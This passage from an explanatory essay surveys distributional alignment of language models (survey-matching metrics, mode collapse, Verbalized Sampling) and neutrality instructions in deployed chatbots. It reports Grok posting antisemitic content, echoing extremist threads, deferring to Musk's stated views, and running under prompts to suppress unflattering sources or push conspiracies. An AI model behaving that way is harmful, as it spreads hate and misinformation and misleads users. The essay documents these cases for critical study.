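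The property is mainly useful to people who want a model to stand in for a population. Sorensen and colleagues mention piloting a survey on a model, and Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, imagines a Californian who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure. It is of little use to someone who asks a chatbot once, and it can do harm on a factual question. In a country where 60% of people think genetically modified foods are dangerous, a model that matched the population would tell six users in ten that these foods are dangerous. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a proportional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They suggest that developers might limit this by first defining a window of reasonable answers.

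### Measuring the match

To score a model, researchers need a number for how far its answers are from the population's. A common choice is total variation distance. If pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that are i, then

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

The formula halves the sum because the sum counts every misplaced answer twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the model and the people have no answer in common. A distance of 0.1 means 10% of the model's answers would have to change to match the people's shares.

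The table shows how three models would score in Wu and Bodhwani's invented city, where residents split 50/30/20 on car-free streets.

| Model's answers (broad / exemptions / no change) | Distance from 50 / 30 / 20 |
|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.10 |
| One third each | 0.17 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 |

A model that picks at random scores much better here than one that always gives the most popular answer. Someone who asks only once might well prefer the second model.

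Total variation treats all wrong answers alike. On a scale from "top priority" to "should not be done", confusing neighbouring answers seems less serious than confusing opposite ends. Some researchers therefore use Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the misplaced answers would have to move along the scale.

### Surveys as the standard

The human shares usually come from opinion polls. OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a US survey run by the Pew Research Center. GlobalOpinionQA, from the same year, gives answers by country from the World Values Survey and a Pew survey of global attitudes. In the original method, a researcher shows the model a question with lettered options, records the probability it assigns to each letter, and compares these probabilities with the share of respondents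 who chose each option.

Sorensen and colleagues note that in the first OpinionQA results, post-trained versions of GPT-3 and Jurassic, another early family of models, resembled the American public less than the base versions did. In the first GlobalOpinionQA results, post-trained models put most of their probability on a few options where people's answers were spread out. Sorensen and colleagues also ran their own comparison using a related measure, Jensen–Shannon distance. For American answers to GlobalOpinionQA, the distance rose from 0.37 for the base version of Llama 2 13B to 0.53 for the post-trained version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The result was reversed for GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, though they were unsure which training its two versions had received. These models are all old now, and later work has shown that reading probabilities off the answer letters understates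 how well post-trained models can match people's answers.

Every such score depends on the reference population. Sorensen and colleagues ask what that population would be for a general system like ChatGPT, and it is hard to think of a good answer. Naming a country may not be enough, because a model can match the country's overall figures while misrepresenting everyone who lives there. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size.

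| | People who choose A | Model's answers that are A | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| The other group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model attributes each group's opinions to the other, but the errors cancel in the total. If the groups were a street's shopkeepers and residents, a council that consulted the model would mistake each group's views for the other's.

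Testing smaller groups would expose the reversal, but smaller groups have fewer respondents. If a survey reached only 40 shopkeepers and half opposed a closure, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. A model that seems off by 0.1 for such a group may not be wrong. Of the studies of distributional pluralism that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, ten compared models with countries or regions, and only five with subgroups.

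### Asking for variety

Asking a model for a particular mixture of answers may not produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this mainly on GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. They also told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected which answer it gave but did not produce a mixture.

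People can follow an instruction to answer A about 70% of the time by keeping count. A model that starts a new conversation for every call cannot do this, because it has no record of its other answers. Its answers vary only because software picks each token at random, so the instruction works only if it makes the model assign A a probability of about 0.7 in every call.

Jang and colleagues tried several other prompts, including ones that named the bias, gave worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The average distance from the requested mixture was 0.52 with the plain prompt and at least 0.43 with each of the others. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that explicitly telling a small model to sample at random made the error larger.

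Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, but OpenAI's maximum of 2 is too low to restore a 70/30 split on some of these tasks. GPT-4o favoured one answer by odds of about a million to one, and Jang and colleagues calculate that restoring the split would take a temperature near 17. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found similarly that changing the sampling or the prompt did not restore enough variety in book reviews and computer code.

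### How preference training could narrow a model

One explanation of this narrowing, or mode collapse, starts from the mathematics of preference training. In its standard form, this training looks for probabilities that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the old model. It maximises

average reward − β × (average of log(new probability / old probability))

where β sets the penalty for moving away. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation of the best solution. Shifting a little probability to an answer with reward r gains r and costs β × (log(new/old) + 1). At the optimum, the gain minus the cost must be the same for every answer, since otherwise it would pay to shift more probability to a better one. Hence r − β log(new/old) is a constant, and rearranging gives

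new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

This formula does not by itself narrow the range of answers. Suppose a base model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and raters like all three equally. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for each answer, so the probabilities don't change.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do not like such answers equally, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias, and use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical a text is. If u is how good an answer really is, the reward becomes

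r = u + α × log(old probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula turns the bias into a power:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u/β)

If the answers are equally good, the last factor drops out, and training raises the old probabilities to a power above 1. With a power of 3, the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are about 89%, 11% and 0.4%, a total variation distance of about 0.29 from the original shares. An opinion that the base model gave once in ten answers now appears about once in 250.

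To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model they used to measure typicality.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, though some of the preference may be deserved. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing may also be more predictable. We can't calculate the power for a real model from these values of α, because the power also depends on β, and because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

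### Rival explanations

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that typicality bias is the only cause. They cite earlier work that attributed the narrowing to the use of a single reward model for people with different preferences, and to an optimisation process that amplifies majority tastes. (The Borda count hidden in preference training is a related problem, since it leaves each answer with one score however much raters disagree.)

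*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which favours whichever answer scores best. The penalty for moving away from the old model only counteracts this, and developers have to tune it carefully. Under the formula, if the answer that started at 10% earns 0.1 more reward than the other two and β is 0.02, its odds are multiplied by exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148, and its share rises to 94%. Typicality bias would have made the same answer rarer, so the two explanations predict different favourites, although both effects could occur in the same model.

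*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies training that marks answers only as right or wrong, describes a further problem with a small β. The ideal solution would keep the old model's proportions among all the right answers. If the model cannot represent that solution, training may push it towards one that concentrates on a few right answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that no answer falls to a probability of exactly zero if the old model gave it some chance. This is consistent with the drop from 10% to 0.4%, after which a user who took 50 samples would probably never see the answer.

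These accounts of preference ratings and rewards are incomplete, because models also narrow without either. Jang and colleagues asked models to sample from five stated distributions and followed OLMo 2, an open model, through its training. The average distance from the targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. About two fifths of the increase came before preference training. The distance for Mistral 7B, whose developer describes its post-training as using only example answers, rose from 0.20 to 0.45. But a version of Qwen2.5 given more training of the ordinary kind, on trillions of extra tokens including computer code, sampled about as well as the original.

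Base models are not reliable samplers either. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions, and all three base models failed on both uneven five-way distributions. Post-training does not always make a model too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were too varied for some datasets, and that training on examples could bring models closer to the target whether they started out too narrow or too varied.

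### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be able to report that other people would answer differently. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of using a model to estimate a group's opinions: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, having the model write 30 simulated answers in a row, and asking it to state the percentages. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people want to read. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers.

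| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

Someone who knew nothing about the group and gave every option an equal share would have scored 0.363. GPT-4 did worse than that when judged by its letter probabilities, but it did much better when it stated the percentages. The early benchmarks measured how these models answer, and underestimated what the models could report about a group's opinions.

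Part of the gap between writing 30 answers and stating percentages is sampling noise, since even a perfect sampler would have been off by 0.115 on average with 30 draws. This noise cannot explain the much larger gap between stated percentages and letter probabilities.

Stated percentages are still only moderately accurate. On the American survey and the book survey, GPT-4's estimates of how a group had answered were off by 0.204, compared with 0.250 for human volunteers. Meister and colleagues do not find GPT-4's smaller error encouraging, since nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about each other. Adding the group's real answers to five similar questions to the prompt made most models more accurate and the simulated groups less stereotyped.

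Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions. They used the standard method for simulating a survey, in which the model answers each question as 100 invented people whose race, sex, age, education, income and party match the population. The combined answers were off by 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the percentages, without invented people.

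The invented people failed partly because their answers were too consistent. When Jang and colleagues asked a persona the same question 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs. Although one real person might be that consistent, thousands of real people share any given set of six characteristics and disagree with one another, and the model gave nearly all of them one opinion. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the error by 21%, but it remained well above the error of the stated percentages.

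Researchers who need individual answers can get the percentages from the model and then use an ordinary random number generator to draw answers in those proportions. Meister and colleagues recommend this for models that describe a distribution of opinions much better than they sample from it. The resulting mixture is only as accurate as the model's percentages.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues based a prompting technique for open-ended requests, Verbalized Sampling, on the gap. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. Their explanation is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is the most typical joke when the user asks for one, but something like the distribution learned from its training text when the user asks for a distribution of jokes. One version of the prompt asks for responses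 from the full distribution, and another asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which brings out unusual ones.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity without making the models less accurate or less safe. When asked directly to name US states, models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. With the technique, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet generated, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text.

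Larger models benefited more, and very small ones may hardly benefit. *Sample What You Say* applied the technique to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and reduced its error by at most 12%.

It is also unclear how much asking for probabilities adds to asking for several responses at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage, and a version that also asked for probabilities scored 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the plain request scored 92.4% and the version with probabilities scored 93.8%. In Jang and colleagues' tests with stated distributions, a list of examples matched the target as well as a list of probabilities did. A user who just wants variety can probably leave the probabilities out.

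For opinions, the more serious limit is that the probabilities may reflect text rather than people. Zhang and colleagues' example of the US states shows a match with text, which is a poor guide to how many people hold an opinion, as with the 30 specialists who wrote more pages than the other 970. "Give five opinions on car-free streets with their probabilities" doesn't specify a population, so the model may fall back on what it has read. "Estimate what percentage of adults in this city would choose each of these three options" is better because it specifies the people and the options, and someone could check the answer against a poll. The version of the prompt that asks for unlikely responses is useful for finding neglected views, but its results are unrepresentative by design.

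### Where post-training helps and where it hurts

If post-training only narrowed models, base models would make the best simulated populations. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found that this depends on how divided the population is. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models and converted total variation distance into a score:

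S = 100 × (1 − distance of the model from the people / distance of equal shares from the people)

A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option an equal share scores 0. If equal shares are off by 0.30 and the model is off by 0.18, the model scores 40. (To keep the score stable on questions where people divide almost evenly, the researchers use each dataset's average for the lower part of the fraction.)

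The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. The models predicted stated opinions better than choices, such as what people would do in a moral dilemma. They did especially badly on conspiracy beliefs and on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, perhaps because post-training discourages both. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

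Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide equally among the options. Where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76% to 24%. On more divided questions, the base models did better. The city's 50/30/20 split has an entropy of about 0.94, which is in the range where post-training tends to lower the score.

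Hu and colleagues' explanation is much like the one Sorensen gave in his lecture. They say that predicting text teaches a model to cover every common answer, while preference training teaches it to concentrate on one good answer. But this doesn't fully fit their test. They read letter probabilities from the base models and asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because each kind of model does better with that method. So post-training made the models worse even at describing a divided population, which doesn't require them to vary their answers. Perhaps a model that has learned to commit to one answer also overestimates how much people agree.

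Post-training helped overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that it added about 6.5 points directly, probably by making models better at following instructions, and subtracted about 1.7 points by making their stated distributions too narrow.

An accurate prediction of national opinion can hide errors about particular groups. On questions chosen because groups answered them differently, the leading models scored 1 to 5 points lower when predicting the answers of a named group than those of the general population. The average drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by how religious people are.

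### Training on survey answers

Developers can also train a model directly on the shares of people who gave each answer. Unlike the reinforcement learning in the previous section, which rewards only the majority's answer, this training uses a measure of error called cross-entropy:

loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

where p is again the people's share and q the model's probability. For a group that splits 55 to 45, a model with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.69, while a model that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time has a loss of 2.08. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical, so the model has no reason to drop the minority's answer.

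In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues proposed training on survey data, but they did not know whether the effect would carry over to new questions. Jo tested this on OpinionQA with a Llama model of only one billion parameters, using 70% of the questions for training and keeping 15% for the final test. The average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers was 0.22 for the original model. After training, it was 0.12 on the questions the model had seen and 0.13 on the new ones. Choosing the best one temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Temperature changes how evenly a model's answers are spread, but cannot correct their order of popularity.

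Training on one topic also helped with others. Jo trained a separate version of the model on each of eight topics, including religion, politics and COVID-19, and tested each version on the other seven. Results improved for nearly every pair of training and test topics. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions.

The side effects were harder to predict. The model trained on OpinionQA did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that training it to spread probability over the letters A, B, C and D made it less accurate on questions with one right answer. Its ordinary conversation did not noticeably change.

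Jo also trained a model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which 100 people answer questions like "Besides books, name something people read". Free answers were harder to match than lettered options, and the distance on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. This model did better on MMLU, but it cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without their punchlines. The training answers were only a few words long, so the model had probably learned to stop too soon. Results from a single model this small are weak evidence of how larger ones would react, and mixing in other training examples might prevent the damage.

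*Sample What You Say* describes a different kind of training, which teaches a model to sample from the distributions it states. This addresses the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, but if the model's stated distribution of public opinion is wrong, its samples would reproduce the error.

There is less evidence on new groups than on new questions. Jo trained and tested on the answers of the American public as a whole, and those totals do not show which group gave which answer. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the model that had both groups the wrong way round would have had the lowest possible loss on the totals. SimBench tests this indirectly with Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted SimBench's mostly unrelated datasets better than the base model and kept the base model's strength on divided questions.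 But it scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version, and Hu and colleagues do not report how it did on particular groups.

Jo's results on topics suggest that training would carry over best to groups whose opinions resemble those in the data, but checking for that resemblance requires asking some of the group's members. A developer could use even a short survey of shopkeepers to test the model, and a user could paste some of the results into the prompt as examples.

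## Neutrality and truth-seeking instructions in deployed chatbots

Researchers can change one sentence of a prompt and measure the effect, but a company that runs a chatbot may change the system prompt, the model and the surrounding software within a few days, and may learn what a sentence does only when users post the chatbot's answers. The best-documented case is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because the company has published much of the wording of Grok's prompts and explained some of its mistakes.

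### Grok's instructions

The instructions for Grok, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X, caused trouble well before the best-known episode. In February 2025, VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to avoid sources unflattering to Musk and Donald Trump. In May, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denialism unprompted.

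*xAI Publishes Grok System Prompts*, an unofficial write-up, quotes the wording that xAI used around that time. Grok was to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold only to "truth-seeking and neutrality". When it explained a post, it was also to challenge mainstream narratives "if necessary". These lines set a goal but also hint that the truth may lie outside mainstream views. Scientific reviews are the mainstream authority on the safety of genetically modified foods, so a model that followed that hint would be more likely to doubt a correct answer on the subject.

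Musk complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and xAI changed the published prompt over the 4 July weekend. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reported that xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as they were well substantiated.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline and later apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives the company's explanation. Late on 7 July, an update to the software that feeds posts to Grok had added a set of old instructions by mistake, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it then ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced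 the three that it blamed:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contains.

### How much the wording explains

Two different sentences about political correctness may therefore have caused the outburst, one that xAI published in early July and one that it says came back by accident. The timing fits xAI's account, since the published sentence had been in place for a few days before the outburst. A similar sentence appears in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of a later prompt, with the added condition that claims rest on empirical evidence instead of anecdotes. If xAI kept a version of the sentence, it presumably did not think the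 sentence was the main cause. But Grok ran on a newer model by then, so its later behaviour cannot show how the sentence affected the older one.

Outsiders also have to rely on xAI's own account of the experiments. Willison noticed that the line about offending people did not appear in xAI's published prompt history, so anyone relying on that history would have been wrong about Grok's instructions while that line was in use.

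If xAI is right about the three lines, the request for truth did not cause the failure. Two of the lines concern tone and engagement. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes xAI's admission that the change made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. That resembles sycophancy, but towards a whole thread instead of one user. The remaining line describes a character who boasts of offending the politically correct. If a model draws its characters from text, the result is less surprising, because a speaker like that often goes on to say something bigoted, and Grok was also instructed to match the tone of a hostile thread.

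xAI stressed that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model. That can be true of what changed on 7 July, but it doesn't clear the model. The same three lines might have produced only rudeness in a model with different training, and nobody has published such a comparison. Musk has blamed the training text for a different fault, its political slant. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said that the internet contains far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing nonsense because "the right doesn't write very much". He gave no figures, though the mechanism is a real one, as with the 30 specialists who outwrote the other 970.

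Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, soon had two faults of its own. According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, Grok could answer "MechaHitler" when asked for its surname, because it had none, searched the web and found the meme. When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI does, and searched for what Musk or the company had said. The prompt's main fault here was what it left out. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The copy of the 13 July prompt also tells Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

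Both repairs address a specific fault, which the instruction to be "truth-seeking" had not done. The 13 July copy also includes a more questionable line, which says that Grok may ignore the restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" if a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan response. This could help when a user demands a one-word answer to a loaded question, but it could also stop someone from getting the case for one side, which OpenAI's rules let a user request.

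404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a "crazy conspiracist" persona that was instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. The persona was entertainment, but xAI ran it alongside a chatbot it advertised as devoted to the truth.

### How OpenAI measures political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. The results are self-reported, and each company also wrote its own definition of bias and used one of its own models as the judge.

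OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, written from a charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative position. A version of GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
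- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one;
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias. Charged questions caused more, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour scored above zero, so either the grader is very strict or it sometimes penalises what the company wants.

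OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most people are not asking about politics. For example, if one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. The test also excluded answers that involve a web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

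### How Anthropic measures even-handedness

Anthropic asks Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. Under the rules in its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should be able to describe each side in a way that side would recognise. It should also give several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but stay factually accurate on every topic. The accuracy requirement makes this more useful than an instruction only to "be neutral", because Claude could survey opinions on car-free streets and still say plainly that a broken mirror brings no bad luck.

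Anthropic puts even-handedness rules in the system prompt of its own app, and says this makes a substantial difference but is not foolproof. It also trains Claude on character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Developers who build applications on Claude don't have to follow the even-handedness rules.

To test the result, Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached one topic from opposite political sides, such as a request to argue for a party's health policy and one to argue for its rival's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly.

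| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | yes |

The top four are too close to rank. GPT-5 might have done better with a system prompt, though Gemini did best without one. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged the other side, and Claude Opus 4.1 came first at 46%. A higher figure is not necessarily better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay has asked for one side and may not want the other included.

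Requiring similar "strength of evidence" in both answers is a more basic problem, because the evidence for two political positions is not always equally strong. If one prompt in a pair asked for evidence that approved genetically modified foods are safe and the other for evidence that they are dangerous, an accurate model would give far more evidence in the first answer. The grader would have to recognise that this difference reflected the facts.

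Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other graders. It agreed with GPT-5 about the even-handedness of individual pairs of answers 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. But agreement does not show that the graders are right. Models trained on similar text may make the same errors, and people may disagree because their politics differ, which a test of political bias should presumably take into account. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified "Far Left" articles 19.2% of the time and "Far Right" ones only 2.0% of the time. Labelling articles differs from comparing two answers, but the tasks are similar enough to cast doubt on model graders' assessments of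 slant.

### What people notice

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans rate the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared answers head to head, making 180,126 evaluations in total.

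On 18 of the 30 questions, people judged nearly all the models' answers to lean left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, but Republicans saw a larger one. In the scores reported in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, negative numbers indicate a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, with 27 topics leaning that way and three showing no slant. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with six topics leaning towards the Democrats, three towards the Republicans and 21 neither way. The topic counts are useful alongside the averages because a model that leaned heavily left on half the topics and equally heavily right on the other half would average zero.

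Westwood and his colleagues then told the models to be neutral. According to Polarization Research Lab, this prompt significantly reduced the perceived left-leaning slant, particularly among Republicans, and users were more satisfied with the answers. With this instruction, a Google model's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments on both sides and a statement that there was no widespread consensus. An Alibaba model's answer without the instruction had argued for abolition and did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

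This is one of the clearer successes for a short instruction. Neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", which a model can add without learning anything new, just as it can answer in French when asked. Some of the improvement may come from this vocabulary rather than a fairer choice of arguments, because people rated how the answers seemed to them. The prompt may also work less well on questions of fact, since the researchers mostly chose topics that depend on values.

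The models could write neutrally on request, but Grimmer told Fox Business that they "can't assess bias in the same way that our respondents could". Hall (2025), in *AI’s Political Architecture*, uses this result to argue that companies should not grade themselves. A model may fail to detect its own slant, and the public has little reason to trust a company's verdict on its own product.

Hall reports that in a later round of the same research, people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models available in late summer 2025, even though Musk had spent months trying to move it away from the mainstream media. No experiment compared Grok with and without the instructions, so they may have moved it to the right from a position further left. But they did not make it look neutral. Grok 4 nevertheless scored 96% on Anthropic's test a few months later.

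Both results can be right, even setting aside differences between versions of Grok. Anthropic mostly measured whether a model helps each side equally when asked, while Hall and his colleagues measured where its answers lean when the user hasn't specified a side. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against car-free streets, but answers "yes, they make cities better" when a user asks whether the city should have more. It would do well on the essays, but opponents of car-free streets would still have grounds to call it biased.

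An outside test from 2026 produced much worse results than the companies' own tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. On elections, 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Because the 90% figure combines three faults, we can't tell from it how many answers were biased. The study suggests that a chatbot can treat two parties alike and still misinform people about the election.

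### Wikipedia's rule as a test case

The instruction "be neutral" may be too short, and a model might do better with a fuller definition. Wikipedia has a carefully documented one. Under its neutral-point-of-view policy, editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. They should also avoid judgmental language and indicate how prominent each opposing view is. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether models could apply the part of the policy that concerns language.

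Three models classified real Wikipedia edits as biased or neutral. The edits came in pairs, one that an editor had flagged as biased and that editor's rewrite. The prompts ranged from a minimal request to Wikipedia's full neutrality policy, with or without ten examples. No combination of model and prompt was more than 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the policy made no statistically significant difference. With it, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 59% to 63% when the prompt had no examples and fell from 61% to 59% when it did.

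Each model applied its own standard of neutrality, and the prompt barely changed it. When given no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the edits biased, although only half of them were. Mistral-Medium called too few of them biased. The models tended to treat emotive words as signs of bias. For example, GPT-4 classified a sentence as biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama one.

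Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to rewrite 200 biased edits and compared the words it removed with those Wikipedia's editors had removed. They tried asking for the rewrite directly and asking the model to criticise the text before rewriting it, each with and without an instruction to change only what was necessary.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | GPT-4's removals that editors also made |
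|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 77% | 37% |
| Rewrite, only necessary changes | 67% | 47% |
| Criticise, then rewrite | 89% | 29% |
| Criticise, then rewrite, only necessary changes | 82% | 36% |

GPT-4 removed most of the words that the editors did, but it also made many other changes. It added or removed about 14 words per edit, not counting very common words, while the editors added or removed fewer than four. In one case the editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while the model rewrote much of the passage. When told to change only what was necessary, GPT-4 made fewer extra changes but missed more of the words that the editors had removed. The editors mostly neutralised text by deleting words, whereas GPT-4 added more words than it deleted, and another editor must check each addition.

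When 147 Americans compared the rewrites without knowing who had written them, they still found GPT-4's more neutral than the Wikipedia editors' about 70% of the time. They also tended to find GPT-4's more fluent, which may have affected their judgments of neutrality. Sometimes, though, GPT-4 had applied the neutrality policy more strictly. The original text of one article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which if anything sounds more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions said that the clinic "claims to treat" them.

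That example also shows why no model could score 100% in the detection test, which treated each editor's version as neutral even though some weren't. The three models are long out of date, and newer ones may well do better. But the comparison between prompts is still informative, because neither the text of the policy nor ten examples conveyed the editors' standard, which lies partly in thousands of past decisions and arguments. The public's standard was easier to satisfy, much as in the study by Westwood and his colleagues.

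### The US government's requirement

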